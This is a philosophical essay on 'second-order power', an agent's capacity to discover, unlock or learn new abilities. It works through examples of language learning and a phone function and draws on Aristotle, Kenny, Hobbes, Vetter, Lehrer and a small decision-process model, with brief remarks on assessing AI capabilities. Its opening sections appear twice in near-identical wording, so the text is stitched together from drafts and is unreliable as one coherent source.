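# Second-order power: the capacity to discover and acquire new abilities

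## What is second-order power?

Second-order power is an agent's capacity to gain new abilities by discovering, learning or unlocking them. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its power is its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whether or not it uses that ability. Philosophers since Aristotle have discussed capacities for acquiring further capacities, and AI researchers encounter the same idea when they assess what their systems can do. People disagree about whether this capacity is part of an agent's power or only a way to get more power later.

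Suppose a woman called Ruth cannot do three things this afternoon. She can't measure a table with her phone, because in two years of owning it she has never noticed that its camera can do this. She can't follow a conversation in Hungarian at forty, though she spoke it with her grandmother until she was six and a few months in Budapest would bring most of it back. She can't speak Turkish, because she has never studied it.

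To measure the table, Ruth only has to find out that the function exists. Her body, training and equipment don't have to change. Measuring with the phone is an *unrecognised ability*, one that an agent has without knowing it. Such abilities don't have to involve gadgets. In *To Mind via Syntax*, a lecture on the linguist Noam Chomsky, Kenny borrows Chomsky's example sentence "I had a book stolen". Most English speakers hear a victim complaining, but the speaker could also be someone who hired a burglar, or a thief whom the police interrupted after the first book. Speakers can understand all three meanings once someone points them out, and Kenny agrees with Chomsky that people may need instruction to notice what the rules they have already mastered allow them to do.

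Ruth's Hungarian is a *latent ability*, because she has its basis but can't use it until something changes or triggers it. Turkish is a *learnable ability*, which she lacks but could gain by practice, instruction or training. She is silent in both languages today, so the difference must lie in what is behind the silence. Another of Kenny's lectures, *The Origin of the Soul*, distinguishes a capacity from its exercise and from its vehicle, which is whatever in a thing gives it the capacity. Whisky has the capacity to intoxicate even in the bottle, and its vehicle is the alcohol. Ruth already has most of the vehicle for Hungarian in whatever her brain has kept from childhood, but she would have to build one for Turkish.

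That distinction is blurry. If her early years left almost no trace, "recovering" Hungarian would mostly mean learning it again. The best evidence either way would be how fast she improves compared with a beginner.

*First-order power* is what an agent can do now with the abilities it has and knows how to use. None of Ruth's three abilities is part of it. *Second-order power* is her capacity to add them to it, through a different process for each. Discovering changes what she knows about her own abilities or about the actions open to her. Unlocking makes a latent ability usable. Learning gives her an ability she didn't have. Real cases often combine these processes. Ruth might hear a Hungarian song and discover that she half understands it, unlock the rest in Budapest, and then have to learn the words for mortgage and tax return, which she wouldn't have known at six.

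Two agents with equal first-order power can differ in second-order power. This would be true of Ruth and her neighbour if he could do everything she can do today, but an injury had left him unable to form lasting memories. He might find the measuring function by chance but forget it by the next morning, and he couldn't learn Turkish. Second-order power depends on how many new abilities an agent could bring into use, and at what *search cost*, meaning the time, resources and risk that looking for them takes. Counting the abilities an agent doesn't yet have wouldn't measure it, because everyone lacks an enormous number.

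### Aristotle, Kenny and Hobbes

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone can be called "a knower". A man who has learned nothing yet is a knower only in that he belongs to a kind of being that can know things. A man who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because he can use that knowledge at will unless something outside prevents him. A man who is currently recognising a particular letter as an A is a knower in the most proper sense. Aristotle insists that moving from being able to learn to having learned is a different kind of step from moving from having learned to using what one knows. Learning changes the learner through repeated passages from one state to its opposite under instruction, but using knowledge doesn't change him in that way. Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that a builder is altered when he uses his skill to build a house.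 He adds that we can say of both a boy and a grown man that he could become a general, but we mean something different in each case, even though the two stages have no separate names.

The grammarian who isn't using his knowledge has first-order power. The unschooled man has second-order power, or at least the kind that metaphysicians now call an iterated potentiality, a potentiality for acquiring a potentiality. Ruth's Turkish fits this scheme well, but her phone's measuring function fits badly. She needs no schooling to use it, which puts her past Aristotle's starting point, yet she can't use it at will because she has never heard of it. Aristotle sorts knowers by how much training they still need, so his scheme doesn't account for an agent's ignorance of its own abilities. Her Hungarian is also an awkward fit, since she once reached the middle stage and slid back.

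The philosopher Anthony Kenny bases his definition of mind on Aristotle's first step, acquiring an ability. He defines mind as the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities, which makes it "a capacity for capacities", and he explicitly calls it a "second-order capacity". Knowing English, for example, is an ability that people exercise by speaking and reading, while having a mind is being able to acquire such abilities in the first place. On this account, babies have minds although they do nothing intellectual yet. Kenny (2013) later defines the intellect as the capacity to acquire *and exercise* such abilities, so one term covers both of Aristotle's steps. P. M. S. Hacker's book *Human Nature* also uses the label, in a section on "First- and Second-order Powers" in the chapter *Powers* (2007).

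Kenny's definition is narrower than second-order power in that it covers only abilities that involve operating with symbols. He denies that computers have minds because, he argues, people and not the machines give the symbols their meaning. Second-order power has no such condition, so a program that found a new way to win at chess would have added to what it can achieve, whether or not the pieces mean anything to it.

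In chapter 10 of his political treatise *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes divides power into two kinds. Natural power is an outstanding faculty of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, are acquired through natural powers or luck and serve as "means and instruments to acquire more". Hobbes compares the growth of power to a falling body, which speeds up as it goes.

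Hobbes's instrumental powers only partly overlap with second-order power. Ruth's savings would help give her a new ability if she spent them on a Turkish teacher, but if they just earned interest, she would only have more of what she already had. Some second-order power is also not instrumental in Hobbes's sense, since a quick memory is a natural faculty. Hobbes comes close to discussing discovery in the following chapter, where he explains that worry about the future makes people inquire into causes, because knowing causes makes them better able to arrange the present to their advantage.

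Hobbes, though, is concerned with recognition by other people. In *Leviathan*, a reputation for prudence is power because it leads people to put themselves under the prudent man's government, and the sciences are only "small powers", partly because people do not acknowledge them in anyone. In this sense, an ability can go unrecognised even when its owner knows about it. Ruth's phone illustrates a different sense, in which an ability is unrecognised if its owner has missed it, whether or not anyone else knows.

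### Opportunity, luck and control

Circumstances can stop an agent from doing something it is generally able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has everything she needs to serve, so she has the *specific ability* to do it. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she loses that specific ability but keeps the *general ability*, because she has trained for years and has served many times.

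To tell a missing opportunity from a latent ability, we can check whether the agent succeeds under normal conditions. The tennis player can serve as soon as she has a racquet, so she lacked only the opportunity. On her first evening in a café full of Hungarians, Ruth still can't join the conversation, so she lacks the general ability as well as the specific one. Tools make this test harder to apply because they can either restore an opportunity or unlock a latent ability. A racquet is part of the normal conditions of tennis, so giving the player one restores an opportunity. A tool that lets an agent do something it has never managed under normal conditions seems closer to unlocking a latent ability. People will disagree about which conditions are normal, and I suspect some of these disagreements can't be settled for computer programs, which have no long history of ordinary use to appeal to.

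## What is second-order power?

Second-order power is an agent's capacity to discover, learn or unlock new abilities. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its power is its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, even if it never uses that ability. Philosophers since Aristotle have discussed capacities for acquiring further capacities, and AI researchers encounter the same idea when they try to determine what their systems can do. It is disputable whether this capacity is part of an agent's power or only a way of getting more power later.

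Suppose there are three things a woman named Ruth can't do this afternoon. She can't measure a table with her phone's camera, because in two years of owning the phone she has never noticed the function. At forty, she can't follow a conversation in Hungarian, which she spoke with her grandmother until she was six, though a few months in Budapest would bring most of it back. She also can't speak Turkish, because she has never studied it.

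To measure the table, Ruth only has to find out that the function exists; her body, training and equipment can stay the same. Measuring with the phone is an *unrecognised ability*, one that an agent has without knowing it. Such abilities don't depend on gadgets. In *To Mind via Syntax*, a lecture on the linguist Noam Chomsky, Kenny borrows Chomsky's example "I had a book stolen". Most English speakers hear a victim complaining, but the same words could come from someone who hired a burglar, or from a thief whom the police interrupted after the first book. Speakers can understand all three readings once someone points them out, and Kenny agrees with Chomsky that people may need instruction to notice the different ways they can apply rules they already have.

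Ruth's Hungarian is a *latent ability*: its basis is present in her, but she can't use it until something changes or triggers it. Turkish is a *learnable ability*, which she lacks but could gain by practice, instruction or training. She speaks neither language today, so the difference must lie in something other than her current behaviour. Kenny's *The Origin of the Soul*, another lecture in the same series, distinguishes a capacity from its exercise and from its vehicle, which is whatever gives a thing that capacity. Whisky has the capacity to intoxicate even while it is in the bottle, and the alcohol is the vehicle. Ruth already has most of the vehicle for Hungarian in whatever her brain has kept from childhood, but she would have to build one for Turkish.

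That distinction is blurry. If her early years left almost no trace, "recovering" Hungarian would mostly mean learning it again. The best evidence either way would be how fast she improves compared with a beginner.

*First-order power* is what an agent can do now with the abilities it has and knows how to use. Ruth's first-order power includes none of her three abilities. *Second-order power* is her capacity to add them, through a different process in each case. Discovering changes what she knows about her own abilities or the actions open to her. Unlocking makes a latent ability usable. Learning produces an ability that wasn't there. Real cases often combine these processes. For example, Ruth might hear a Hungarian song and discover that she half understands it, unlock the rest in Budapest, and then have to learn the words for "mortgage" and "tax return", which she didn't know at six.

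Two agents can have equal first-order power and very unequal second-order power. Suppose Ruth's neighbour can do everything she can do today, but an injury has left him unable to form lasting memories. He could discover the measuring function by chance, but he would forget it by the next morning, and he could not learn Turkish. An agent's second-order power depends on how many new abilities it could bring into use, and at what *search cost*, meaning the time, resources and risk involved in looking for them. Counting the abilities Ruth and her neighbour lack would not show the difference between them, since everyone lacks an enormous number.

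### Aristotle, Kenny and Hobbes

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone can be called "a knower". A man who has learned nothing yet is a knower only in that he belongs to a kind of being that can know things. A man who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because he can use his knowledge at will unless something external prevents him. A man who is now recognising a particular letter as an A is a knower in the most proper sense.

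Aristotle insists that the step from being able to learn to having learned is different in kind from the step from having learned to using what one has learned. Learning changes the learner, who passes repeatedly from one state to its opposite under instruction. Using what he has learned doesn't change him in that way, and Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that a builder is altered when he builds a house. He adds that "he could become a general" means something different when said of a boy than when said of a grown man, even though the two stages have no separate names.

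The grammarian at rest has first-order power. The unschooled man has second-order power, or at least the kind that metaphysicians now call an iterated potentiality, which is a potentiality for acquiring a potentiality. Ruth's Turkish fits this scheme well, but her phone's measuring function does not. She needs no schooling to use it, so she is past Aristotle's starting point, yet she can't use it at will because she doesn't know it exists. Aristotle classifies people by the change they must still undergo before they are actively knowing, and this classification doesn't account for an agent's ignorance of its own abilities. Ruth's Hungarian is also hard to place, since she once reached the middle stage and then slipped back.

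The philosopher Anthony Kenny defines mind as the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities, which makes it "a capacity for capacities". Knowing English is an ability that people exercise by speaking and reading, and having a mind is being able to acquire abilities like this. Kenny can therefore say that babies have minds although they do nothing intellectual yet. He calls the mind a "second-order capacity". Kenny (2013) later defines the intellect as the capacity to acquire *and exercise* such abilities, which includes both of Aristotle's steps. P. M. S. Hacker's book *Human Nature* also has a chapter, *Powers* (2007), with a section on "First- and Second-order Powers", so the label has some history in philosophy.

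Kenny's definition is narrower than second-order power because it covers only abilities that involve operating with symbols. He also denies that computers have minds, arguing that people, not the machines, give the symbols their meaning. Second-order power has neither restriction. A program that found a new way to win at chess would have added to what it can achieve, whether or not the pieces mean anything to it.

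The political philosopher Thomas Hobbes divides power into two sorts in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651, reprinted in part by the study guide SparkNotes). Natural power is an outstanding faculty of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, are those that people acquire through their natural powers or luck and use as "means and instruments to acquire more." Hobbes compares the growth of power to the motion of heavy bodies, which speed up as they go.

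These instrumental powers only partly overlap with second-order power. Ruth's savings help give her a new ability if she spends them on a Turkish teacher, but if they only earn interest, she has more money and can't do any new kind of thing. A quick memory adds greatly to her second-order power, yet Hobbes would class it as a natural faculty rather than an instrumental power. He comes close to discussing discovery in the following chapter, where he explains that worry about the future makes people inquire into causes, because knowing causes makes them better able to arrange the present to their advantage.

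Hobbes, though, is concerned with recognition by other people. In *Leviathan*, a reputation for prudence is power because people more willingly put themselves under a prudent man's government, and the sciences are only "small powers", partly because people do not acknowledge them in anyone. Ruth's measuring function is unrecognised because Ruth herself has missed it, and it would remain so even if all her neighbours knew about it.

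### Opportunity, luck and control

An agent can also fail to act for reasons other than a gap in its abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains this with the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has the *specific ability* to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she loses that specific ability but keeps the *general ability*, because she has trained and has served many times.

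Readers of Aristotle have worried about the same puzzle, with a builder instead of a tennis player. Some of Aristotle's remarks seem to imply that a builder has the capacity to build only when bricks are available. In *Dynamic Modalities and Teleological Agency*, Nawar (2021) reports Stephen Makin's more charitable reading, that a builder without bricks keeps the capacity but can't exercise it. Nawar finds difficulties in this reading, but he thinks the alternative is worse because it would imply that someone could be a doctor one moment and not the next.

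The racquet example also helps to distinguish a missing opportunity from a latent ability. The player can serve as soon as the ordinary conditions for serving are restored. Ruth still can't join in on her first evening in a café full of Hungarians, because she lacks the general ability to speak Hungarian as well as the specific one. Tools make this test harder to apply. A racquet is part of the normal conditions of tennis, so providing one restores an opportunity, whereas a tool that lets an agent do what it has never managed under normal conditions looks more like unlocking. People will disagree about which conditions are normal, probably most of all for computer programs, which have no long history of ordinary use.

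An agent can also do something by luck, without knowing how to do it. Suppose Ruth, jabbing at her phone in a bad temper, happens to open the measuring function and gets the length of the table. In some sense she was able to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Alfred Mele with distinguishing *simple* ability, which someone who rolls a six with a fair die had, from *intentional* ability, which requires some control over the result. How much control is contentious, and control probably comes in degrees. First-order power is closer to intentional ability, because it covers only abilities that the agent knows how to use. Ruth's lucky jab therefore doesn't add to her first-order power until she has worked out which button she pressed and can press it again when she wants to.

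### Changing oneself and being changeable

A lump of clay can become almost any shape, but nobody would call it powerful for that reason. The idea is again Aristotelian. As Nawar explains the view, an active capacity is a source of change in another thing, or in the thing itself "insofar as it is other", while a passive capacity is a capacity to undergo change. Fire has an active capacity to heat, and water has a passive capacity to become hot. The quoted phrase allows for cases like a doctor who treats her own illness, since she acts as a doctor and undergoes the treatment as a patient.

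Like the doctor, Ruth both directs and undergoes the change when she learns Turkish from a grammar book. When she picked up Hungarian from her grandmother at the age of two, she directed very little of it. Most adult learning falls somewhere between these cases, and when there is a teacher, it is hard to say who is directing the change. Aristotle hesitated between saying that a pupil isn't "acted upon" at all and recognising a special sense of alteration, in which something develops towards its own nature instead of having one quality replaced by its contrary.

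Second-order power in the full sense is also active, meaning that the agent can choose to extend its abilities when that would serve its goals. On Nawar's reading of Aristotle, fire heats any suitable thing it touches, while a doctor's use of medical skill depends on what the doctor wants, and the same skill could heal or harm. If Ruth hires a teacher, the power is still largely hers, because she starts the process and can stop it. If a computer program's owners could retrain it for a new task, but the program can do nothing to bring the retraining about, then the program has only the passive kind of power and its owners have the active kind. Passive changeability still matters, since someone may well use it, but the distinction affects whose power one is measuring.

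### A small formal model

Much of the technical work on power uses a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which is a model of choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose Ruth can be in one of three states: beginner in Turkish, speaker of Turkish, or employed as a translator. Each month she picks an action. As a beginner she can rest, which changes nothing and has a reward of 0, or study, which has a reward of −1 and makes her a speaker with probability 0.2. As a speaker she can apply for a job, which she is sure to get, with a reward of 0. Once employed, she works and receives a reward of 10 every month. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of what happens next depend only on her present state and action, not on how she got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Under the policy "always rest", Ruth's total reward stays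 at 0. Under the policy "study, then apply, then work", she studies for an average of 1/0.2 = 5 months, with an average total reward of −5, which the reward of 10 from her first month of work more than offsets.

Over the coming month, resting is worth 0 and studying −1, so the beginner seems to have nothing better to do than rest. Her prospects look much better over a few years, because learning Turkish moves her to a state where new actions are available. An MDP can therefore represent some second-order power naturally, and a measure such as POWER, which averages the best value attainable from a state over many reward functions, can detect it. But whoever writes the model has to list the states and actions first. "Study" is on Ruth's list, and its odds are known. The measuring function on her phone is harder to represent. If the list includes it, the model omits her having to find it, and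 if the list leaves it out, no policy can reach it.

Developers, regulators and users judge an AI system by what it can do, but its abilities change. A system that fails a task in testing may succeed with a better prompt, a new tool or further training, and some systems can help make these changes themselves. Anyone who calls such a system weak or powerful must therefore decide whether to count only the abilities it had when tested or also those it could acquire.

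## Is being able to acquire an ability the same as having it?

If Ruth starts lessons next week, she could be speaking Turkish in two years. One could argue that she already has the power to speak it and needs the two years only to use that power. This argument depends on the *collapse principle*, that if an agent can become able to do something, it can already do it. If the principle is true, second-order power collapses into first-order power, and someone who could learn a thousand skills already has them.

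The collapse principle is similar to one in modal logic, the study of possibility and necessity. In many modal systems, whatever is possibly possible is also possible. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibility is necessary for ability without being sufficient, since there are many possible acts that a given agent can't perform. Supporters of the collapse principle therefore can't just borrow it from logic and need an argument about abilities in particular.

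### Abilities with dates

Most abilities take time to use. A baker who has run out of flour can still make a loaf for tomorrow's breakfast, though she has to buy flour, knead the dough and wait for it to rise first. Nobody would say that she can only acquire the ability to bake it. Ruth has to enrol in a language class, learn the verb endings and practise speaking before she can hold a conversation. Her preparations take much longer than the baker's, but they aren't obviously different in kind.

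Philosophers of free will have developed the tools for making this argument precise. Many of them define free will as the ability to do otherwise, so they have to work out what a person could have done, and when. Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, credits Keith Lehrer and Richard Taylor with arguing in 1965 that "can" statements have two dates, one for the ability and one for the act, so that "S can do A" is short for "S can, at *t*1, do A at *t*2". In Lehrer's example, a man borrows money and promises to repay it a week later. On day 1 he has enough money, so he can, on day 1, repay the debt on day 7. On day 2 he mishandles his finances, so he can't, on day 2, repay the debt on day 7. The two statements give the same date for the act but different dates for the ability.

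Obligations seem to work the same way. Smith, in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, describes someone who on Tuesday night ought to give her students a list on Wednesday, but who by Wednesday can't, and so no longer has the obligation. This gives some support to treating long-horizon abilities as real. If Ruth promises today to interpret at a Turkish wedding in two years, she has promised something she can do, even though she hasn't started learning Turkish.

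With both dates in place, "able now to speak Turkish in two years" describes an ordinary ability with a long horizon, and second-order power looks like first-order power seen from further back. The collapse principle also becomes more careful:

> If an agent can, at *t*1, bring it about that it can, at *t*2, do A at *t*3, then it can, at *t*1, do A at *t*3.

Let *t*1 be today, *t*2 the end of Ruth's course and *t*3 the following evening. Ruth can complete the course and could then hold the conversation, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain what she still lacks.

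A dated ability, meaning an ability to do something on a particular day, can also be lost before that day comes. Ten years ago, Ruth had the ability to speak Turkish this evening, because she had time to learn it. Like the borrower, she has since lost that ability, because she can no longer learn Turkish in time.

### The surgeon who can't operate tonight

A clever school-leaver could become a surgeon, but she can't take out an appendix tonight. Her case refutes the undated collapse principle, according to which "she can become able to operate" implies "she can operate". It doesn't refute the dated version. A defender of that version can say that she is able now to operate in fifteen years but not able now to operate tonight, and that only the operation tonight matters to a patient with appendicitis.

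When no time is specified, it's easy to confuse being able to acquire an ability with having it, because "can" is so flexible. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argues that saying something can happen means that its happening is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. He can speak Finnish in the sense that, unlike an ape, he has a suitable larynx and nervous system. Yet he warns readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter, because his speaking Finnish isn't compatible with a larger set of facts that includes his lack of training. He adds that replacing "can" with "ability", "capacity", "power" or "potentiality" doesn't help, since none of these words seems to stand for a fixed set of facts. Someone who concludes that Ruth can speak Turkish because she can learn it, and then books her for a meeting tomorrow, has switched from the smaller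 set of facts to the larger one.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it. If Lewis meant logical compatibility, as Garrett assumes, Lewis's lack of training doesn't rule out his speaking Finnish. A stricter standard might save the account, such as compatibility with both the facts and what we know about how people come to speak languages. The dates would then help to settle which facts to hold fixed. Ruth can't change her lack of training before this evening, but she can change it before an evening two years away.

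The principle causes more trouble when someone applies it repeatedly. A healthy baby can become able to read, then to pass exams, then to study medicine, and eventually to perform heart surgery. Applied at each step, the principle implies that she can already perform heart surgery. By similar chains, she and nearly every other baby can fly an airliner, forge banknotes and conduct an orchestra. The triviality objection is that if almost everyone has almost every power, calling someone powerful is uninformative.

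Adding dates to abilities partly answers the objection that counting acquirable abilities makes everyone equally powerful, because dated abilities compete for time. Suppose Ruth has forty working years ahead of her and there are ten crafts, each of which would take her ten years to master. She could master any four of them, which gives 210 possible sets, but not five. Someone who needs only five years per craft could master any eight. Both could master any single craft, so they differ only in which combinations they could master. The dated principle therefore doesn't make everyone equally powerful, but it still credits many people with the ability to perform heart surgery thirty-five years from now, which doesn't help a hospital that needs a surgeon today.

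### Potentialities for potentialities

The philosopher Barbara Vetter's concept of iterated potentiality fits such chains well, though she designed it to explain possibility. Vetter (2021), in *Essence, Potentiality, and Modality*, sets out to do this through the potentialities of things, where a potentiality is roughly a generalised disposition, such as the fragility of a vase. Ordinary potentialities don't cover every possibility. Liquid water has no potentiality to break, but it has the potentiality to freeze, and ice has the potentiality to break. Vetter therefore says that water has an iterated potentiality to break. Koslicki, in *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*, gives Vetter's human example. Someone who has not yet learned the violin has an iterated potentiality to play it if she has the potentiality to acquire the potentiality to play. On Vetter's theory, something is possible if and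 only if some object or objects have, had or will have an iterated potentiality for it.

These chains can involve several objects. When water freezes and then breaks, the same water has each potentiality in turn, but a violin teacher also has an iterated potentiality for her *student* to play well. Vetter even credits herself with an iterated potentiality for her great-granddaughter to be a dancer, because she has the potentiality to have a child, who could have a child, who could have a daughter, who could dance. Such a great-granddaughter is possible, but we would not ordinarily count this potentiality as one of Vetter's abilities.

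A theory of possibility has to be this generous, because leaving out something possible would be a mistake. But a measure of power built on iterated potentialities would face the triviality objection again. Vetter's treatment of water also counts against the undated collapse principle, at least for potentialities, because she grants that water can acquire the potentiality to break but denies that liquid water has it.

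Vetter's remarks on human abilities in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* suggest the same conclusion. She observes that if she can't ride a bicycle, cycling isn't a salient option when she is deciding how to get to her office today. The word "today" matters because if she were planning her journeys for next spring, learning to cycle might be an excellent idea, and she would be right to include it in her options.

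That paper also covers a case in which the gap between acquiring and having disappears. A dead electrical wire could be rigged to become live as soon as a conductor touches it. Philosophers say the wire lacks the disposition to conduct electricity when touched, even though it conducts whenever anyone tests it. The distinction doesn't matter to an electrician about to touch the wire with a screwdriver. For practical purposes, the collapse principle is harmless when acquisition is instant and certain, but it becomes more misleading as delay and uncertainty grow.

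In Lehrer's example, a comatose patient would move his arm if he tried, because he would gain the ability to move it along with the ability to try. But he can't try, so he can't begin the process that would give him the ability. With the wire, someone only has to touch it to begin the process. Most people would say the patient is simply unable to move his arm.

### The speaker who got his English back

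Some abilities that an agent can't use seem much closer to being its own than others. Ruth can use neither Hungarian nor Turkish tonight, yet it feels natural to say that her Hungarian is still "in there". *Grammars as objects of knowledge* (Tsohatzidis, 2020) reconstructs a dispute between Noam Chomsky and Anthony Kenny that is a good test of whether that feeling is right.

In 1980 Chomsky imagined an English speaker who suffers brain damage that leaves the language centres of his brain intact but makes him unable to use English in speech, comprehension or even thought. Later the effects recede and he regains the use of English without further exposure to it. Chomsky thinks the man knew English throughout. Since the man had no capacity to use English while he was injured, Chomsky concludes that knowing a language can't be the same as having a capacity to use it.

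Kenny accepted that the man still knew English, but asked why we shouldn't also say that the man kept the capacity to speak it and merely couldn't exercise it for a while, since he would use English again "without any of the normal acquisition processes". Chomsky replied in 1988 that Kenny had invented a new concept of ability and given it all the properties of knowledge. He insisted that the man had lost the ability to speak English in the normal sense of "ability".

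Tsohatzidis sides with Kenny and points to sleep. A footballer can't play and a conductor can't conduct while asleep. If people lost every ability they couldn't exercise at the moment, both would lose their skills each night and instantly regain them each morning, even though such skills take considerable training to acquire. This is a good argument for distinguishing between having an ability and being able to exercise it, but it is less clear that it applies to the injured man. Waking the conductor restores the normal conditions for conducting, while the injured man has kept something important but can't speak English under even the most favourable conditions.

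Tsohatzidis adds the case of a child of English-speaking parents who suffers brain damage a few weeks after birth, can never use any language, and dies on its tenth birthday. He thinks it obvious that this child never knew English, and concludes that we can't attribute linguistic knowledge without referring to behaviour at some time. Chomsky could answer that the damage prevented more than behaviour. It came before the child had learned any English and kept it from understanding any afterwards, so the child would have had no English to preserve. Either way, the child resembles Ruth with Turkish far more than it resembles Chomsky's adult.

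Kenny's phrase about acquisition suggests measuring how close an agent is to having an ability by how much of the normal learning the agent can skip. If a beginner needs twenty-four months to learn to speak Hungarian and Ruth needs six, she skips three quarters of the learning. Chomsky's speaker skips all of it, and Ruth would skip none of it in learning Turkish. On this scale, latent abilities are closer to possession than learnable ones, though the difference is one of degree.

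### Potential in Nussbaum's theory of capabilities

Potential can matter without already being an ability. The political philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability in *Women and Human Development* (2000). *Basic capabilities* are the innate equipment people need to develop more advanced ones. A newborn has the basic capability for speech, though she can't speak yet. *Internal capabilities* are developed states of a person that enable her to act if her circumstances allow it. An adult who has learned to think and talk about politics has an internal capability for political speech. She has the *combined capability* only if her surroundings also allow such speech, which they don't if the police arrest people for criticising the government.

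Nussbaum developed these distinctions to work out what governments owe their citizens. She thinks governments should secure combined capabilities, at least up to some threshold, and that a child's basic capabilities are a reason to feed, protect and teach the child. The collapse principle without dates would make this duty meaningless, because a government could claim that every illiterate adult in the country can already read, since each of them could learn, and then close the evening schools.

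Potential matters a great deal for some purposes and very little for others. A medical school is right to look for applicants who could become surgeons, but a hospital filling tonight's rota needs people who are surgeons now, and it would be negligent to accept candidates on evidence of potential alone.

### Deadlines, steps and control

The question of whether Ruth can speak Turkish has no useful answer without a deadline. For example, she may be able to do it within two years but not within two months. Even with a deadline, the answer may depend on events that haven't happened yet. Lehrer imagines that Dan has promised to repay a debt at a pawnbroker's shop on Friday between one and two o'clock. On Thursday he has the money and is nearby, but on Friday morning a tornado carries the shop away. Lehrer concludes that Dan could not have repaid the debt there as promised. Over two years, more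 ordinary events could stop Ruth from learning Turkish, such as her teacher emigrating or her job taking up her evenings. Claims about what an agent could learn to do are therefore partly forecasts and call for the same caution as other forecasts.

The number of steps also matters, and it can make even the dated collapse principle fail. On Romy Jaster's "success view", as simplified in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has an ability if and only if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. If the threshold is 70 per cent, and Ruth would pass the beginners' course in 80 per cent of cases and, after passing it, the advanced course in 80 per cent, then she can pass the beginners' course and would afterwards be able to pass the advanced one. But her chance of passing both, starting from today, is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which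 is below the threshold. She can therefore become able to pass the advanced course without being able, today, to pass it by the end of the programme. With ten such steps, her chance of completing them all would be about 11 per cent.

A later deadline can improve Ruth's chances. If she has time to retake each course once, and her attempts are independent, her chance of failing a given course both times is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Her chance of passing both courses is then 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent. Long chains are therefore less of a problem for an agent that can retry after failing than for one that gets a single attempt.

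It also matters who carries out the steps. In Lehrer's analysis of "could have", as Kittle presents it, we decide whether someone could have done something by looking for a possible world in which she does it, and which has the same laws of nature as ours and differs from it only minimally. Any advantage she has in that world but actually lacks must result from something she does herself. Doing that thing must not depend on other advantages she lacks, unless she would have gained those through earlier steps of her own.

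Kittle illustrates the rule with Adina, who has a plane to catch. Even if she stays at home, she could have caught it by taking a taxi to the airport. A possible world in which a mysterious chauffeur forces her into his car and delivers her to the terminal on time is no evidence of her ability. By the same reasoning, Ruth's future training counts in her favour if she would get it by enrolling and studying, but not if she would get it by being kidnapped and held in Ankara until she was fluent.

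Lehrer meant his analysis to show that people can be able to do otherwise even if determinism is true. Kittle argues that it fails at this but offers useful insights into the relevant kinds of ability. Lehrer also never defines an "advantage", and Kittle discusses the objection that the notion already depends on that of ability. The requirement of minimal difference works well enough for a taxi ride, but a world in which Ruth has spent two years studying Turkish may differ from ours in many ways. Kittle gives the example of a world that differs too much, in which he can play Rachmaninoff's second concerto because he has practised daily since childhood. Lehrer's rule about the agent's own steps is still useful for judging second-order power, but it needs a separately chosen deadline.

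Hiring a teacher still counts as one of Ruth's own steps because her power to learn remains active. She also has to know which steps to take. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz gives the example of a woman who is free to dial any number on a safe but can't open it without the combination.

Chomsky's injured speaker has nothing to relearn and may speak English again within weeks, so he is closer to speaking it than Ruth is to speaking Turkish. But on this account, if he can only wait for his brain to heal, recovering his English is not within his power. It would be if he could start a treatment, even by pointing at a bottle of pills.

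## Does an unknown ability count as power if the agent could find it?

Ruth would have to change a good deal before she could speak Turkish, but she might not have to change at all to open a locked safe. Suppose her new flat has a safe with a keypad, and the landlord has forgotten the combination. She can enter any sequence of digits, including the one that opens the safe, but like Schwarz's woman at the safe, she doesn't know which one it is.

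There are at least three views on whether Ruth has the power to open the safe. On the *inclusive view*, she already has it, because she can make the movements that would open the safe. On the *know-how view*, she doesn't, because an ability counts only if the agent knows how to use it. On the *search view*, she has it to the extent that she could find the combination.

### Arguments for each view

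The best argument for the inclusive view is that if Ruth finds the combination on a slip of paper under a drawer, she can open the safe at once. Her fingers and the lock haven't changed, so she seems to have learned about an ability she already had. If abilities are a kind of power, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had an unknown power all along. The inclusive view also suits anyone worried about accidents, because a toddler who doesn't know what the knob on a gas cooker does can still turn it, and a parent would be wrong to rely on the child's ignorance.

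Some logicians count strategies in this way. Marc Pauly's logic of coalition power describes when a group of agents has a strategy that guarantees an outcome. He designed it for games with perfect information, where nobody has to guess a combination. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yuan, 2019) extends this logic. Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina later added knowledge to Pauly's logic, but they didn't require agents to know anything about their strategies, as Naumov and Tao (2017) point out in *Together We Know How to Achieve*.

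But the inclusive view gives Ruth the same power over the safe as a former tenant who remembers the combination. It also implies that anyone with a keyboard has the power to log in to a stranger's bank account, because they are physically able to type the password.

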